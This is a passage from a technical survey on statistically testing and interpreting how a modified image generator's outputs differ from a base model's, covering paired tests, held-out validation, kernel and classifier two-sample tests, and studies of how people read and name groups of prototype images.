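All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt are not. If a prompt for a reading corner gains the prototype with one seed, it will often gain it with other seeds too.

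Suppose the 10,000 pairs come from 2,500 prompts with four seeds each. In the extreme case, all four pairs of a prompt switch together, so the 160 gains come from 40 prompts and the 100 losses from 25. Counting prompts instead of pairs, McNemar's statistic is 15²/65 ≈ 3.5, and p rises to about 0.06.

Even a slight correlation between the changes in images from the same prompt can alter the test's result. With $s$ seeds per prompt and a correlation of $r$, the variance is multiplied by about $1+(s-1)r$. The prototype passed so narrowly that a correlation of 0.02 would raise its p-value to 0.0003, just above the threshold.

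The solution is to treat each prompt as one unit. The program adds up the gains and losses over a prompt's seeds, and a permutation test swaps the labels for all of that prompt's pairs together. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) follows the same principle by averaging the scores of several noisy copies of an image before testing. Collections of real users' prompts may contain many versions of one prompt, which belong in the same unit. For a fixed number of images, more prompts with fewer seeds each therefore usually provide more information.

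### Finding groups on one sample and testing them on another

The Bonferroni correction requires a known number of tests. But FINC, for example, selects its top group because it has the largest excess, so that group will show an excess in the images used for the search. Dividing 0.05 by the number of groups FINC displays does not account for all the other directions it could have selected.

The usual solution is to find groups in one set of images and test them on held-out images:

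1. Split the prompts into two sets, keeping all the seeds of a prompt and both images of each pair together.
2. Find the groups using the first set.
3. Fix the rule for membership, such as a prototype and a minimum similarity to it.
4. Apply the rule to images from the second set and run the test once.

New seeds for the old prompts would confirm the finding only for those prompts. New prompts show whether it applies more widely.

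Prototypes learned from the pooled images are a partial exception. If the algorithm didn't use information about which model made each image, it couldn't favour groups that differ between the models, so a permutation test of all 200 prototypes on the same images is valid with a Bonferroni correction. Picking the ten largest changes and correcting for only ten tests would still be wrong.

Correcting for only ten tests is valid with held-out images, because luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. The threshold is then 0.005 instead of 0.00025. If the true rates of gain and loss match those in the example, a test on 10,000 new, independent pairs has a power of about 82% with the looser threshold and 52% with the stricter one. A real change of this size would therefore fail the stricter test almost half the time, so failing it is not good evidence that nothing changed.

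### Maximum mean discrepancy and the witness function

Counting requires groups, but some tests work directly with embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy, the type of distance behind KID, can test whether two sets of images differ at all. Its witness function, which shows where they differ, is the score that MMD-critic uses to find criticisms, applied to the two models' images:

$$w(x)=\frac1n\sum_i k(x,m_i)-\frac1n\sum_i k(x,b_i)$$

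Here $m_i$ and $b_i$ are the embeddings of images from the modified and base models, and $k$ measures their similarity to $x$. The discrepancy is the difference between the function's average values on the two sets (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021, *A Witness Two-Sample Test*).

In a simple case, the similarity is 1 if both images contain the prototype and 0 otherwise. The witness function at an image with the prototype is then 0.036 − 0.030 = 0.006, which is the prototype's change in frequency.

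An image with a high value can still be ordinary. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) discusses this in particle physics, where an ordinary event can belong to a surplus because too many events like it occurred, while a single bizarre event may contribute little to the overall difference. Here, the base model also made 300 images with the prototype, so someone looking for strange images could easily miss the change.

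### Choosing test locations

The witness function has a value for every possible image, so it is hard to display when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Its highest points also may not be the best places to test, because the similarities there may be very noisy. *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues, 2016) instead searches for a few test locations where the difference is largest relative to the noise.

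For $J$ locations $v_1,\dots,v_J$, let $z_i$ be the list of differences $k(m_i,v_j)-k(b_i,v_j)$. The test statistic is

$$\lambda=n\,\bar z^\top S^{-1}\bar z$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of these lists and $S$ is their covariance. If the two sources are the same, $\lambda$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $J$ degrees of freedom. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that, for large samples, a lower bound on the test's power rises with the true value of $\lambda$. They therefore move the locations step by step to increase $\lambda$ on half of the data, then run the test on the other half. If they used the same half for both, the chi-squared distribution would no longer describe the effect of chance.

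In the example, with one location at the prototype and the all-or-nothing similarity, $z_i$ is 1 for the 160 gains, −1 for the 100 losses and 0 for all other pairs. The average is 0.006 and the variance is about 0.026, so $\lambda$ is about 13.9, almost the same as McNemar's statistic. The method was designed for independent samples, but it also benefits when the samples are actually paired, because it uses the differences within pairs.

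One experiment compared photographs of actors with happy, neutral and surprised expressions to photographs of actors showing fear, anger and disgust. With 201 photographs per set, the test detected the difference in 99.8% of trials with optimised locations but in only 65.6% with random ones. The average learned location emphasised the nose, the upper lip and the lines around a smile. It was easy to interpret because all the faces were cropped and aligned. Generated images of scenes such as kitchens and beaches lack this alignment, so a learned location would have to be represented by the images nearest to it.

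In another experiment, the locations were words that distinguished papers on Bayesian statistics from papers on neuroscience. The top seven included "markov", "spike" and "cortex", which make sense, but also "iii".

### Comparing two generators with real images

*Informative Features for Model Comparison* (Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to two generators and a set of real images. They note that ordinary two-sample tests had found that every GAN's images differed from the real ones, which is true but not very useful. They therefore test which generator's images are closer to the real ones at each location. The locations can be real images, so a viewer sees pictures instead of vectors.

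One experiment compared a GAN after 15 and 17 training passes through a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers used 40 real images of one digit as locations and 2,000 images from each source, and repeated this 200 times. The two extra passes improved the generated 6s but made the 3s and 9s worse. The later model is a modified version of the earlier one, although two more passes are a much simpler change than fine-tuning a text-to-image generator.

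This approach can show that the modification made the images worse, not just different, but it can also miss changes. If the base model makes too many terriers and the modified model too few by the same amount, both are equally far from the real images and the test finds no difference between them. The researchers also warn that optimised locations may be meaningless if the test finds no significant difference.

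### Classifier two-sample tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, then measure its accuracy on held-out images. If the sets have the same source, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test images. Readers can understand an accuracy of 70% without knowing anything about kernels. The images that the classifier labels most confidently also show where the sets differ.

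However, accuracy is a poor way to detect a rare change. If the prototype is the only difference in the example, the best possible classifier labels an image "modified" if it contains the prototype and "base" otherwise, and is right 50.3% of the time. With 20,000 test images, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points, so the 0.3-point improvement over guessing would probably go unnoticed.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident the classifier is. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) treats the classifier as a witness function with only two possible values, and points out that continuous values give the test more statistical power. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) compares the average of a continuous value, the classifier's log-odds, between the two sets.

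If one image of a nearly identical pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier that memorised the first will give the second the wrong label. Accuracy could then fall below 50%. Keeping both images of each pair in the same set prevents this.

A classifier can also succeed by using differences that no viewer would notice. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared GAN images with photographs pixel by pixel, every test separated them almost perfectly, no matter how good the images looked. The GANs had left faint checkerboard patterns. They then used features from an image-recognition network instead of pixels, which made the tests focus more on what natural images contain. A modified generator could leave similar traces, so even a classifier with 99% accuracy might not have found a visible difference.

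### Visual explanations of a test result

In *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the images, and the parts of images, that make a test significant. Their statistic is

$$S=\frac{nm}{n+m}\|\mu_X-\mu_Y\|^2$$

where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average embeddings of two sets with $n$ and $m$ images. An image's influence score is the drop in $S$ when they remove it. For a heat map, they calculate how sensitive $S$ is to each part of the encoder's internal representation of the image.

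The researchers first compared 200 squares with a set of 40 squares and 160 ellipses. As expected, the ellipses mostly had positive scores, and the squares in the mixed set mostly had negative ones. For photographs of healthy and diseased retinas, scores tended to rise with disease severity. Heat maps for brain scans highlighted the hippocampus, whose volume they had used to define the two groups.

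These are sensible results on problems with known answers. Removing the images with the highest scores also raised the p-values, but this is weaker evidence, because removing the images that contribute most to a difference will normally reduce it in any two sets, even random ones. Similarly, a heat map appears whether or not the test is significant. For a modified generator, a useful control would be to make the same maps for two sets of base-model images with different seeds, to see what they highlight when there is no difference to explain.

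### Tests based on generative paths

To test whether two sets of images come from different sources, English and colleagues train one denoising network on each set, add noise to held-out images, and use both networks to remove it. An image's score is the difference between the two networks' errors. If the average scores of the two held-out sets differ significantly under a permutation test, they conclude that the sources differ. Poorly trained networks reduce the test's power but do not cause extra false alarms, because training excludes the held-out images.

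One experiment compared a set of only handwritten 3s with a set in which 10% of the images were 8s. With 200 training and 200 test images per set, the best version of the method detected the difference in 66.8% of trials, compared with 41.6% for the best existing method. But a different version did best on CT scans, and on pictures of shoes, two of the four versions did worse than an existing method at every sample size. The researchers therefore advise choosing the version in advance or correcting for having tried several.

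The scores can also help locate the images responsible for a difference between sets. In a test with points in a plane, 10% of one set came from a different source. When these points formed a new cluster, the scores ranked them almost perfectly above the rest. When they formed a stretched version of an existing cluster, only about 40% of the top-ranked points came from the different source. The p-value applies to the whole set, so a high score for one image is not a statistically significant finding about that image.

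A base diffusion model and its modified version are already denoising networks, so they might provide the scores without further training. A permutation test would still be valid, since it works for any scoring rule fixed before anyone examines the held-out images. English and colleagues did not try this.

### Effect size and significance

The p-value depends on the number of images and on how they are related, even if the size of the change stays the same:

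| Comparison | Change in frequency | p | Below 0.00025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent images per model | 0.6 points | 0.018 | No |
| 10,000 independent pairs | 0.6 points | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 2,500 prompts, all four seeds switching together | 0.6 points | 0.06 | No |
| 50,000 independent images per model | 0.6 points | 0.0000001 | Yes |

The last p-value is tiny, yet the modified model still produces only six more such images per thousand. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise. With 10,000 independent images per model, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and with 50,000 it runs from 0.4 to 0.8.

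Any change to a generator's weights probably alters the frequency of almost everything at least slightly, so with enough images, nearly every group would become statistically significant. It is therefore better to choose a minimum change that matters, such as half a percentage point, and report the confidence interval along with the p-value. The relative change is also useful, because a rise of 0.6 percentage points, from 3.0% to 3.6%, is a 20% increase.

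P-values from comparisons with different sample sizes shouldn't be used to rank changes. *MedForj* (2025) had 8,016 real brain scans but only 1,000 synthetic ones from each method. It repeatedly drew 1,000 of the real scans to keep the tests comparable, and recorded how often the test found a difference.

Adding changes of known size to the data shows how small a difference a test can detect. *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (2025) distorts data by known amounts and runs each test 100 times per amount. One could similarly replace different shares of the modified model's images with pictures of striped awnings, repeat the whole search for each share, and find the smallest share that it reliably detects. Without this check, it is hard to know how large a change a search could have missed when it finds nothing.

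### What a passed test leaves open

A significant result on held-out images shows that the group's frequency changed between these two models. The change could still be due to chance in the training run, which a placebo tests for.

A low p-value also does not show that the group's members share one property. Suppose the 300 base images in the example consist of 150 lamplit kitchens and 150 snowy roofs, which the encoder places close together. If the modified model makes 210 lamplit kitchens and still makes 150 snowy roofs, the total rises to 360. With the same numbers of gains and losses, the p-value would be the same if all 360 images were of one kind. Testing new images would confirm the result, because the membership rule would mix kitchens and roofs again.

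Testing the two parts separately on new images would show that only the kitchens became more common, but someone first has to notice that the group contains two kinds of image.

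## How people read a set of prototype images

A person who looks at the images may notice that a group mixes lamplit kitchens with snowy roofs, which a significance test won't reveal. That person usually sees a grid of about nine to 20 images that best match the prototype. If the prototype stands for part of an image, the grid may show small crops, or a heat map may mark the relevant area of each image. A comparison of two generators can also show each image from the modified model next to its partner from the base model.

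People can feel certain about what they see in a grid of images and be wrong, so researchers give them tasks with answers that can be checked, such as finding an image that doesn't belong. The studies described here show how well people read grids of images, but they involve classifiers or similar recognition models. None of them compares a generator before and after a change, so they don't show how well people recognise a modification's effects.

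### Intruders, missing images and names

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, gave 72 people three such tasks. The researchers had built LCBM, a classifier that learns its own concepts without concept labels, and wanted to know whether people could make sense of them. Each participant answered 18 questions, half about LCBM's concepts and half about those of an earlier model, BotCL:

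- **Find the intruder.** Four of five images represent one concept, and the participant picks the one that doesn't.
- **Complete the set.** The participant sees four images of a concept and picks another that belongs with them.
- **Name the concept.** The participant describes a set of images in one or two words, or writes "no pattern".

To score the names, the researchers turned them into embeddings with a text encoder and measured how similar they were. LCBM did better on all three tasks:

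| Task | Measure | LCBM's largest lead over BotCL |
|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder | Accuracy | 25% |
| Complete the set | Accuracy | 64% |
| Name the concept | Similarity of the names | 0.35 |

These are the largest differences, so the typical ones were smaller. They also don't show how well people understood LCBM's concepts. For example, a 25-point lead could mean 95% correct against 70%, or 45% against 20%, which is the score expected from picking one of five images at random. Each participant answered 18 questions across three tasks and two models, or only about three per task for each model. If everyone got the same questions, the results depend heavily on a few concepts.

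A viewer who finds the intruder has seen some difference between it and the other images, but the choice doesn't show which difference. In one of the study's examples, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. The choice of intruder also matters, because a viewer can spot a beach among four lamplit kitchens without noticing the lamplight. A daylit kitchen would be a better intruder, and for a modified generator, it could come from the base model's images.

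Completing a set is closer to the definition of a visual concept, because the viewer has to recognise the shared property in another image. But the wrong options in this study came from other concepts, so a viewer could often succeed by noticing a broad theme. The study also drew its images from those that activated each concept most strongly, so the results don't show whether people would recognise weaker examples.

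Similar names show that viewers agree, but the name may be too broad, such as "kitchen" for lamplit kitchens. Answers of "no pattern" need to be counted separately, because otherwise a set of images that nobody could name would get a perfect score for agreement. People also tend to look for objects, which can make other shared features, such as background or shape, harder to name. One of LCBM's concepts grouped animals and objects with dark backgrounds, and another seemed to group long, slender things.

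### Names that fit the grid but not the group

A common way to check a name is to ask people whether it fits the best-matching images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of those images that the name covers. The check ignores images that fit the name but don't belong to the group.

Suppose an algorithm finds a group of 600 images, mostly lamplit kitchens, in a pool of 20,000. Two people suggest different names:

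| Name | Images in the pool that fit | Group members that fit | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3,000 | 600 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Lamplit kitchen | 660 | 570 | 95% | 0.90 |

"Kitchen" has higher recall than "lamplit kitchen", but four fifths of the kitchens are outside the group. Fitting the name "lamplit kitchen" is clearly more correlated with belonging to the group.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used this correlation to test names for neurons, the individual units of a network. For $N$ images, it is

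$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activity for image $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the image fits the name and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations.

Having people check every image would have cost about $600 per name. A small random sample is cheaper, but it may contain no images that fit a rare name. So the researchers mostly showed people images that activated the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, predicted would fit the name. They then gave less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen this way, so that the estimate still described the whole collection. This required about 30 times fewer images than random sampling.

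Human error is a bigger problem when a name fits few images than when it fits many. In a small trial, paid online raters were wrong 13% of the time. If a rater with that error rate checked all 20,000 images for lamplit kitchens, they would mark about 574 of the 660 that show one, but also about 2,500 that don't. To reduce such errors, Oikarinen and colleagues combined several people's answers, and in one version also used SigLIP's prediction.

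Their main study tested names from five automatic methods for 100 neurons in each of two classifiers. The best method's names had an average correlation of only 0.18 in one classifier and 0.15 in the other, or 0.21 and 0.24 with SigLIP's predictions included. Rating errors probably lowered these figures, and a neuron may respond to several unrelated things that no single name covers. The best method was the only one designed to explain the full range of a neuron's activity. The researchers think some of the others gave names that were too specific because they used only the images that activated a neuron most.

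A name for a group of generated images needs the same check, which means looking for images outside the group that fit the name and images in the group that don't.

### Prototypes that mix several ideas

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, examined ProtoPNet and two related classifiers, ProtoPool and PIPNet. They could often guess from a single image what a prototype stood for. But comparing that image with the closest training image often showed that the prototype stood for several things at once. On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, they found it hard to guess even a concept like zebra stripes.

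These are the researchers' own impressions, but measurements on photographs of birds support them. For each prototype, the researchers recorded which parts of the bird it highlighted across all the test images. None of the three classifiers had prototypes that consistently highlighted the same part. PIPNet did slightly better than the other two, but much worse than its developers had reported when they used only the ten closest images per prototype. Using all the test images probably explains some of this gap, but Schlinge and colleagues also used a different measure and divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid instead of 28 × 28, so each square covered more of the bird.

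If a prototype mixes two ideas, people may be able to separate them. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel et al., 2025) tested this with 54 people and prototypes from PIPNet, using photographs of birds, cars and pets. Each participant looked at ten prototypes for one of these categories and decided whether each was inconsistent, meaning that its image patches showed more than one thing. If so, they labelled each patch "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else". A program then copied the prototype and trained one copy to respond to the A patches and the other to the B patches. Participants then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

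| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged an improvement | Agreement between participants' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The researchers chose the ten most suspicious prototypes for each subject, using a program that looked for prototypes whose patches formed separate clusters in the embedding space. People usually saw a mixture where the program had found one, but because of how the prototypes were chosen, the high rates of inconsistency don't mean that most prototypes are mixtures.

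Participants' approval of the splits is weaker evidence, since they were judging the result of their own labels. A better test would mix in random splits without telling participants which were which. Participants agreed much less about the pets, and the researchers suspect that some of those prototypes contained more than two ideas. People forced to sort three ideas into two concepts would disagree in this way.

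Splitting a group of generated images should be even simpler, because it needs no retraining. After a viewer separates the kitchens from the roofs, averaging the embeddings of each part gives two prototypes to test separately on held-out images.

### Coherent groups and wrong conclusions

A coherent group can also lead people to a false conclusion. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this for slice discovery, which sorts a recognition model's errors into groups called slices. Slices are meant to help people notice, for example, that the model fails to detect stop signs in snow.

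The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. As a baseline, they made slices from randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of 20 images each. For each slice, the students described a kind of image they thought the model did worse on and marked the images that matched their description.

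To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 matching photographs and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than for that kind of object in general. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they found too few matching photographs. Of the other 136, 51% were correct:

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Average number of matching images, out of 20 |
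|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The two algorithms' slices looked equally coherent, but only Domino's led to significantly more correct descriptions than random errors did. For these two algorithms, the number of matching images hardly predicted whether a description was correct (rank correlation 0.06). When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall, so coherence did not guarantee a correct description. The analysis covers only about 80 descriptions, so a modest relationship is still possible.

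Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms are designed to select errors. A slice may contain the few photographs of snow that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right.

People also described the same slice differently. Three participants saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. One slice that all three participants agreed on showed broccoli on pizza.

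Johnson and colleagues measured how often users are right, but evaluations of later tools have reported users' preferences or plausible conclusions, which don't show this. In a user study of *HiBug2* (2025), all four participants preferred it to its predecessor on every criterion, including the coherence of the slices. With *VISLIX* (2025), an expert who noticed snow in some images investigated further and concluded that snow or branches covering a car could affect its detection.

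The same mistake is easy to make with a generator if an algorithm clusters only the image pairs with the highest change scores. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs changed a lot, and 20 of those show bicycles. A grid of those 20 would be coherent, and a viewer might conclude that the modification affects bicycles. But if the 10,000 pairs include 400 with bicycles, only 5% of the bicycle pairs changed a lot, the same rate as for all pairs. Comparing new prompts for bicycles with new prompts for other things would reveal the mistake.

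### Top images and random members

Several participants in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted to see more than the top 20 images. One wanted to retrieve other images to check how good their description was.

Randomly chosen members of a group are better evidence about the whole group than its top members are. If 20 random members all show lamplit kitchens, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the group does. Twenty top images don't support that conclusion, because the remaining members could show almost anything. Top images are still useful for forming a first idea of the shared property, which is likely to be clearest in them. A good display would therefore include both, in separate, labelled grids, along with some images that just missed the threshold for membership.

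An optional filter in *Prototypes of the Mind* keeps 20 of the 50 images that most strongly activate a prototype, choosing ones with similar CLIP embeddings. If 30 of the 50 showed lamplit kitchens and 20 showed snowy roofs, a random 20 would include about eight roofs, but the filtered 20 might include none.

The filter could also lead the viewer to the wrong name. Suppose the images in a group share a film-like grain but show dogs, streets and portraits. CLIP is better at recognising subjects than grain, so the filter might choose 20 images of dogs, and the viewer would call the group "dogs".

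The researchers compared grids with and without the filter and concluded that the prototypes kept their meanings, such as frontal faces, sports scenes and text. They judged this themselves, and only for prototypes closely linked to particular brain areas. The comparison doesn't show that the filter would also preserve the meaning of groups of generated images, which may be less coherent.

### Heat maps and before-and-after pairs

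A heat map helps when the shared property is a small part of a complicated scene, but it can direct attention away from something important. Schlinge and colleagues tested this by drawing a box around the most strongly highlighted 5% of an image's pixels and adding noise everywhere else. If the box contained everything that mattered, the prototype's response should have stayed almost the same. The results were mixed. The maps worked best for PIPNet, while ProtoPNet's prototypes seemed to depend on larger areas than the maps showed.

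Even an accurate map shows only where to look. If it highlights a lamp, the viewer still has to work out whether the images share the lamp's shape, its brightness or the colour of its light.

For a modified generator, before-and-after pairs should make it easier to name what a group of images has in common. Viewers who see 20 lamplit kitchens alone may describe them only as kitchens, but next to the base model's daylit versions, the lamplight stands out. A useful study would have some viewers name a group from single images and others name it from pairs, then test both sets of names on new images.

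Pairs have a disadvantage too. Almost any two images differ in some detail, such as the position of a chair, and a viewer who expects a difference may settle on one unrelated to the group. Viewers should therefore see several pairs, in random left-right order, mixed with pairs from a placebo modification.

A grid that shows only images that joined a group can exaggerate drift, because the modification may just have changed which seeds produce that kind of image. The display should also include images that left the group.

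### Predicting what changes next

Viewers can show that they understand a group without naming it, by predicting what will happen in new images. Oikarinen and colleagues mention an earlier study that used no names. People looked at the images that activated a neuron most and least, then predicted whether other images would activate it strongly.

In a version for generators, viewers could first study some before-and-after pairs from a group. They would then see a new base image that the membership rule selects, along with two altered versions of it, one from the modified model and one from a placebo. They would pick the version that shows the change they studied. Someone who guesses on all 100 trials of such a test will get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time.

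Viewers could score high without understanding this particular group, for example if the modified model's images were all slightly blurrier than the placebo's. Other viewers should therefore study randomly chosen pairs from the same modified model and take the same test. If the viewers who studied the group score higher, they learned something from it that applies to new images.

The test can also show how well the name alone conveys the change. Another group of viewers would see only the name, such as "warmer light". If they do as well as those who studied the pairs, the name probably captures what viewers learned from the pairs. If they do much worse, people can recognise the change, but the name doesn't describe it well enough.

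## Why a real group may have no good name

A group can become more common on held-out images even though nobody finds a phrase that fits it. This happens for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. For example, someone who finds a mixed group can split it, but if every image has shifted slightly, it is better to measure the shift than to look for a better name.

### How many groups people can interpret

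The best evidence on how often people fail to see what images have in common comes from encoders and other recognition networks, not from generators. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 such networks on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. For each network, they computed the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair of images and broke it down into 50 dimensions:

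$$S_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{50}W_{ik}W_{jk}$$

$W_{ik}$ is the weight of image $i$ on dimension $k$, and it can't be negative. Two images are similar if both have high weights on the same dimensions, so the images with the highest weights on one dimension form something like a group.

The researchers picked 1,059 representative dimensions and showed the top 64 images for each to online raters, 432 of whom passed an attention check. The raters chose one of four labels: semantic (a shared object or idea), visual (a shared look, such as a colour or texture), both, or neither.

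By majority vote, raters labelled only 19% of the dimensions semantic. The labels depended strongly on whether a similar dimension occurred in other networks. Raters labelled 78% of the dimensions most specific to one network neither semantic nor visual, but only 4% of the most widely shared ones. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% were semantic or both semantic and visual, and the remaining 16% were purely visual.

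The "neither" votes don't look careless. When the researchers split the raters at random, the two halves agreed on the majority label 77% of the time for a typical "neither" dimension, compared with 43% for a semantic one. The design of the image grids probably explains few of the "neither" labels. Each grid showed at most one image per category, so a dimension that responds mainly to one kind of object would have looked jumbled. But in the least shared tenth of the dimensions, about 71% of the variation in weights was between images of the same kind of object.

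The network-specific dimensions also mattered as much to each network's similarities as the shared ones did. How widely a dimension was shared had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much removing it damaged the reconstructed similarities. Clustering images with a single encoder could therefore easily produce groups along dimensions that nobody can interpret.

### The encoder compares images differently from people

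Mahner and colleagues also used the dimensions to predict which of three images people would pick as the odd one out. The trained networks were right 43.8% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for guessing. No network could be right every time, because people disagree with one another, but the gap between these networks and human judgment is probably still large.

Encoders also differ from each other. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, developed a method, RDX, that finds images which one encoder places close together and another doesn't. For each image $i$, RDX ranks all the other images by distance, once with encoder A and once with encoder B. If $r^A_{ij}$ and $r^B_{ij}$ are the two ranks of image $j$, the difference is

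$$G_{ij}=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{r^A_{ij}-r^B_{ij}}{\min(r^A_{ij},\,r^B_{ij})}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and tanh limits the result to between −1 and 1. The division makes differences between near neighbours count most. An image that ranks 1st with A and 101st with B has a fraction of −100, while one that ranks 500th and 600th has a fraction of −0.2. RDX then clusters the images whose values are strongly negative and shows a small grid from each cluster.

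One comparison of the image encoders DINO and DINOv2 used photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. DINOv2's distinctive groups mostly corresponded to the kind of animal, such as siamangs in varied surroundings. DINO's groups included animals behind fences, distant animals among branches, and poor-quality pictures such as video screenshots. A simple classifier still identified the animals about equally well from either encoder's embeddings, with 91.8% accuracy for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2. Both sets of embeddings therefore contained information about the kind of animal, but only DINOv2 consistently placed images of the same kind close together.

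Another comparison used four species of maple and two versions of CLIP, the original and one fine-tuned on nature photographs. Each version had five grids of nine images. Four of the fine-tuned version's grids showed a single species, and the fifth had seven images of one species. Three of the original version's grids contained all four species. Kondapaneni and colleagues suspect that the original CLIP organises maples more by colour or season.

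RDX selects images on which the encoders disagree, so these examples don't show how often encoders disagree. They do show that a viewer may fail to name a good group. The RDX paper points out that most people can't tell maples apart, so although a grid of silver maples has an exact name, only a botanist would think of it, and most viewers would probably write "leaves" or "trees".

### Groups that mix properties

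A feature or group can also contain unrelated things. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on CLIP embeddings to describe collections of photographs, and found that several unrelated things sometimes activated the same feature. It kept only 3,103 features, about a tenth, after dropping those that never became strongly active and those that were active too often. This doesn't show how many of the dropped features were mixtures, because a feature could also be dropped for being weak.

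A group can also be mixed because every image in it has two properties at once, and a viewer may report just one. In Mahner and colleagues' study, raters judged whether dimensions were semantic, visual or both. All ten chose "both" for a dimension that consisted of outdoor close-ups of plants, mostly in green tones. They agreed less on other dimensions that the majority labeled "both", and those who disagreed split almost evenly between "semantic" (44%) and "visual" (42%).

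The two kinds of mixture lead to opposite errors. If half of a group shows lamplit kitchens and half shows snowy roofs, the name "lamplit kitchens" fits few images outside the group but misses half of those in it, and splitting the group helps. If every image shows green plants outdoors, the name "plants" covers the whole group but also fits houseplants and dried flowers. Adding a word to the name helps with this error.

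### Texture, colour and layout

People have thousands of words for objects but few for how surfaces, colours and compositions can resemble each other. A modified generator might place its subjects slightly lower in the frame, or make skin, wood and cloth smooth in a similar way. A photographer might have a term for such an effect, but most viewers wouldn't.

In Mahner and colleagues' study, the boundary between the labels "visual" and "neither" was the least clear. Raters who disagreed with a "visual" majority chose "neither" 43% of the time, more often than any other label. Mahner and colleagues suggest that subtle textures can look like no pattern.

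They also had three language models describe the image grids. For one dimension that most raters called visual, one model mentioned round, dial-like objects with metallic or antique finishes, another circular objects with radial patterns, and the third circular objects and polished materials. All three descriptions may fit the grid, but they don't show whether the images belong together because of their roundness, their shine or their radial lines. Across all the dimensions, scores based on the models' descriptions correlated at 0.76 with the share of raters who saw a semantic pattern, but only at 0.54 with the share who saw a visual one.

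Simple measurements can help when a group is hard to name. The researchers used 18 image statistics, including brightness, contrast, edges and colour, to predict the weights on each dimension. Given one dimension that raters labelled "visual" or "both" and one that they didn't, the statistics predict the first better about 73% of the time. So it makes sense to compute such statistics for an unnamed group before giving up on it.

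### Shifts of degree

A modification may change a property slightly in every image instead of creating a new kind of image. Suppose the roundness of objects in a generator's images follows a normal distribution, and the modification makes every image rounder by a fifth of a standard deviation. A group consists of all images that are at least two standard deviations rounder than the base model's average. Out of 10,000 images from each model, about 228 from the base model and 359 from the modified model belong to the group. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the counts are about 14 and 26, so the group almost doubles.

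If a modification makes every image a little rounder, including those of houses and shoes, the group that changed most would easily pass a significance test with enough images. Its top members would show balls, plates and wheels, so a viewer would call it "round objects" and wrongly conclude that the modified model draws more of them. The images just above the group's threshold would look like those just below it.

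Kondapaneni and colleagues make a similar point about networks. If a feature responds to all round shapes but most strongly to circles, a grid of its top images will show circles, and the viewer may think it responds only to circles. They acknowledge that RDX has a related weakness, because a small grid cannot show a property that varies continuously. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it suggests plotting the property for all the images, before and after the modification, to see whether the whole distribution moved or only a separate cluster appeared. If the whole distribution moved, "slightly rounder, in all images" is a better description than any noun.

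### Images that share a prompt pattern

Some groups have nothing visible in common because what they share is in their prompts. Suppose a modification affects how the generator processes the word "birthday". Birthday cakes lose their candles, birthday cards gain illegible text, and a dog at a birthday party becomes a different breed. All these pairs get high change scores, but a viewer may find no pattern without reading the prompts, where the shared word is obvious.

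The DriftScope search by Laria and colleagues can return words whose images change in different ways, because its score counts any change to a word's images. PromptSplit's groups are easier to describe in this respect, because the examples in a group have to be similar in both prompt and image.

A prompt pattern may also have no obvious name. Many people would take a while to notice that the prompts in one of CompCon's searches were alliterative. Comparing word frequencies in the prompts inside and outside the group finds the simplest patterns, and testing new prompts with and without the suspected word can confirm them.

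### Familiar descriptions

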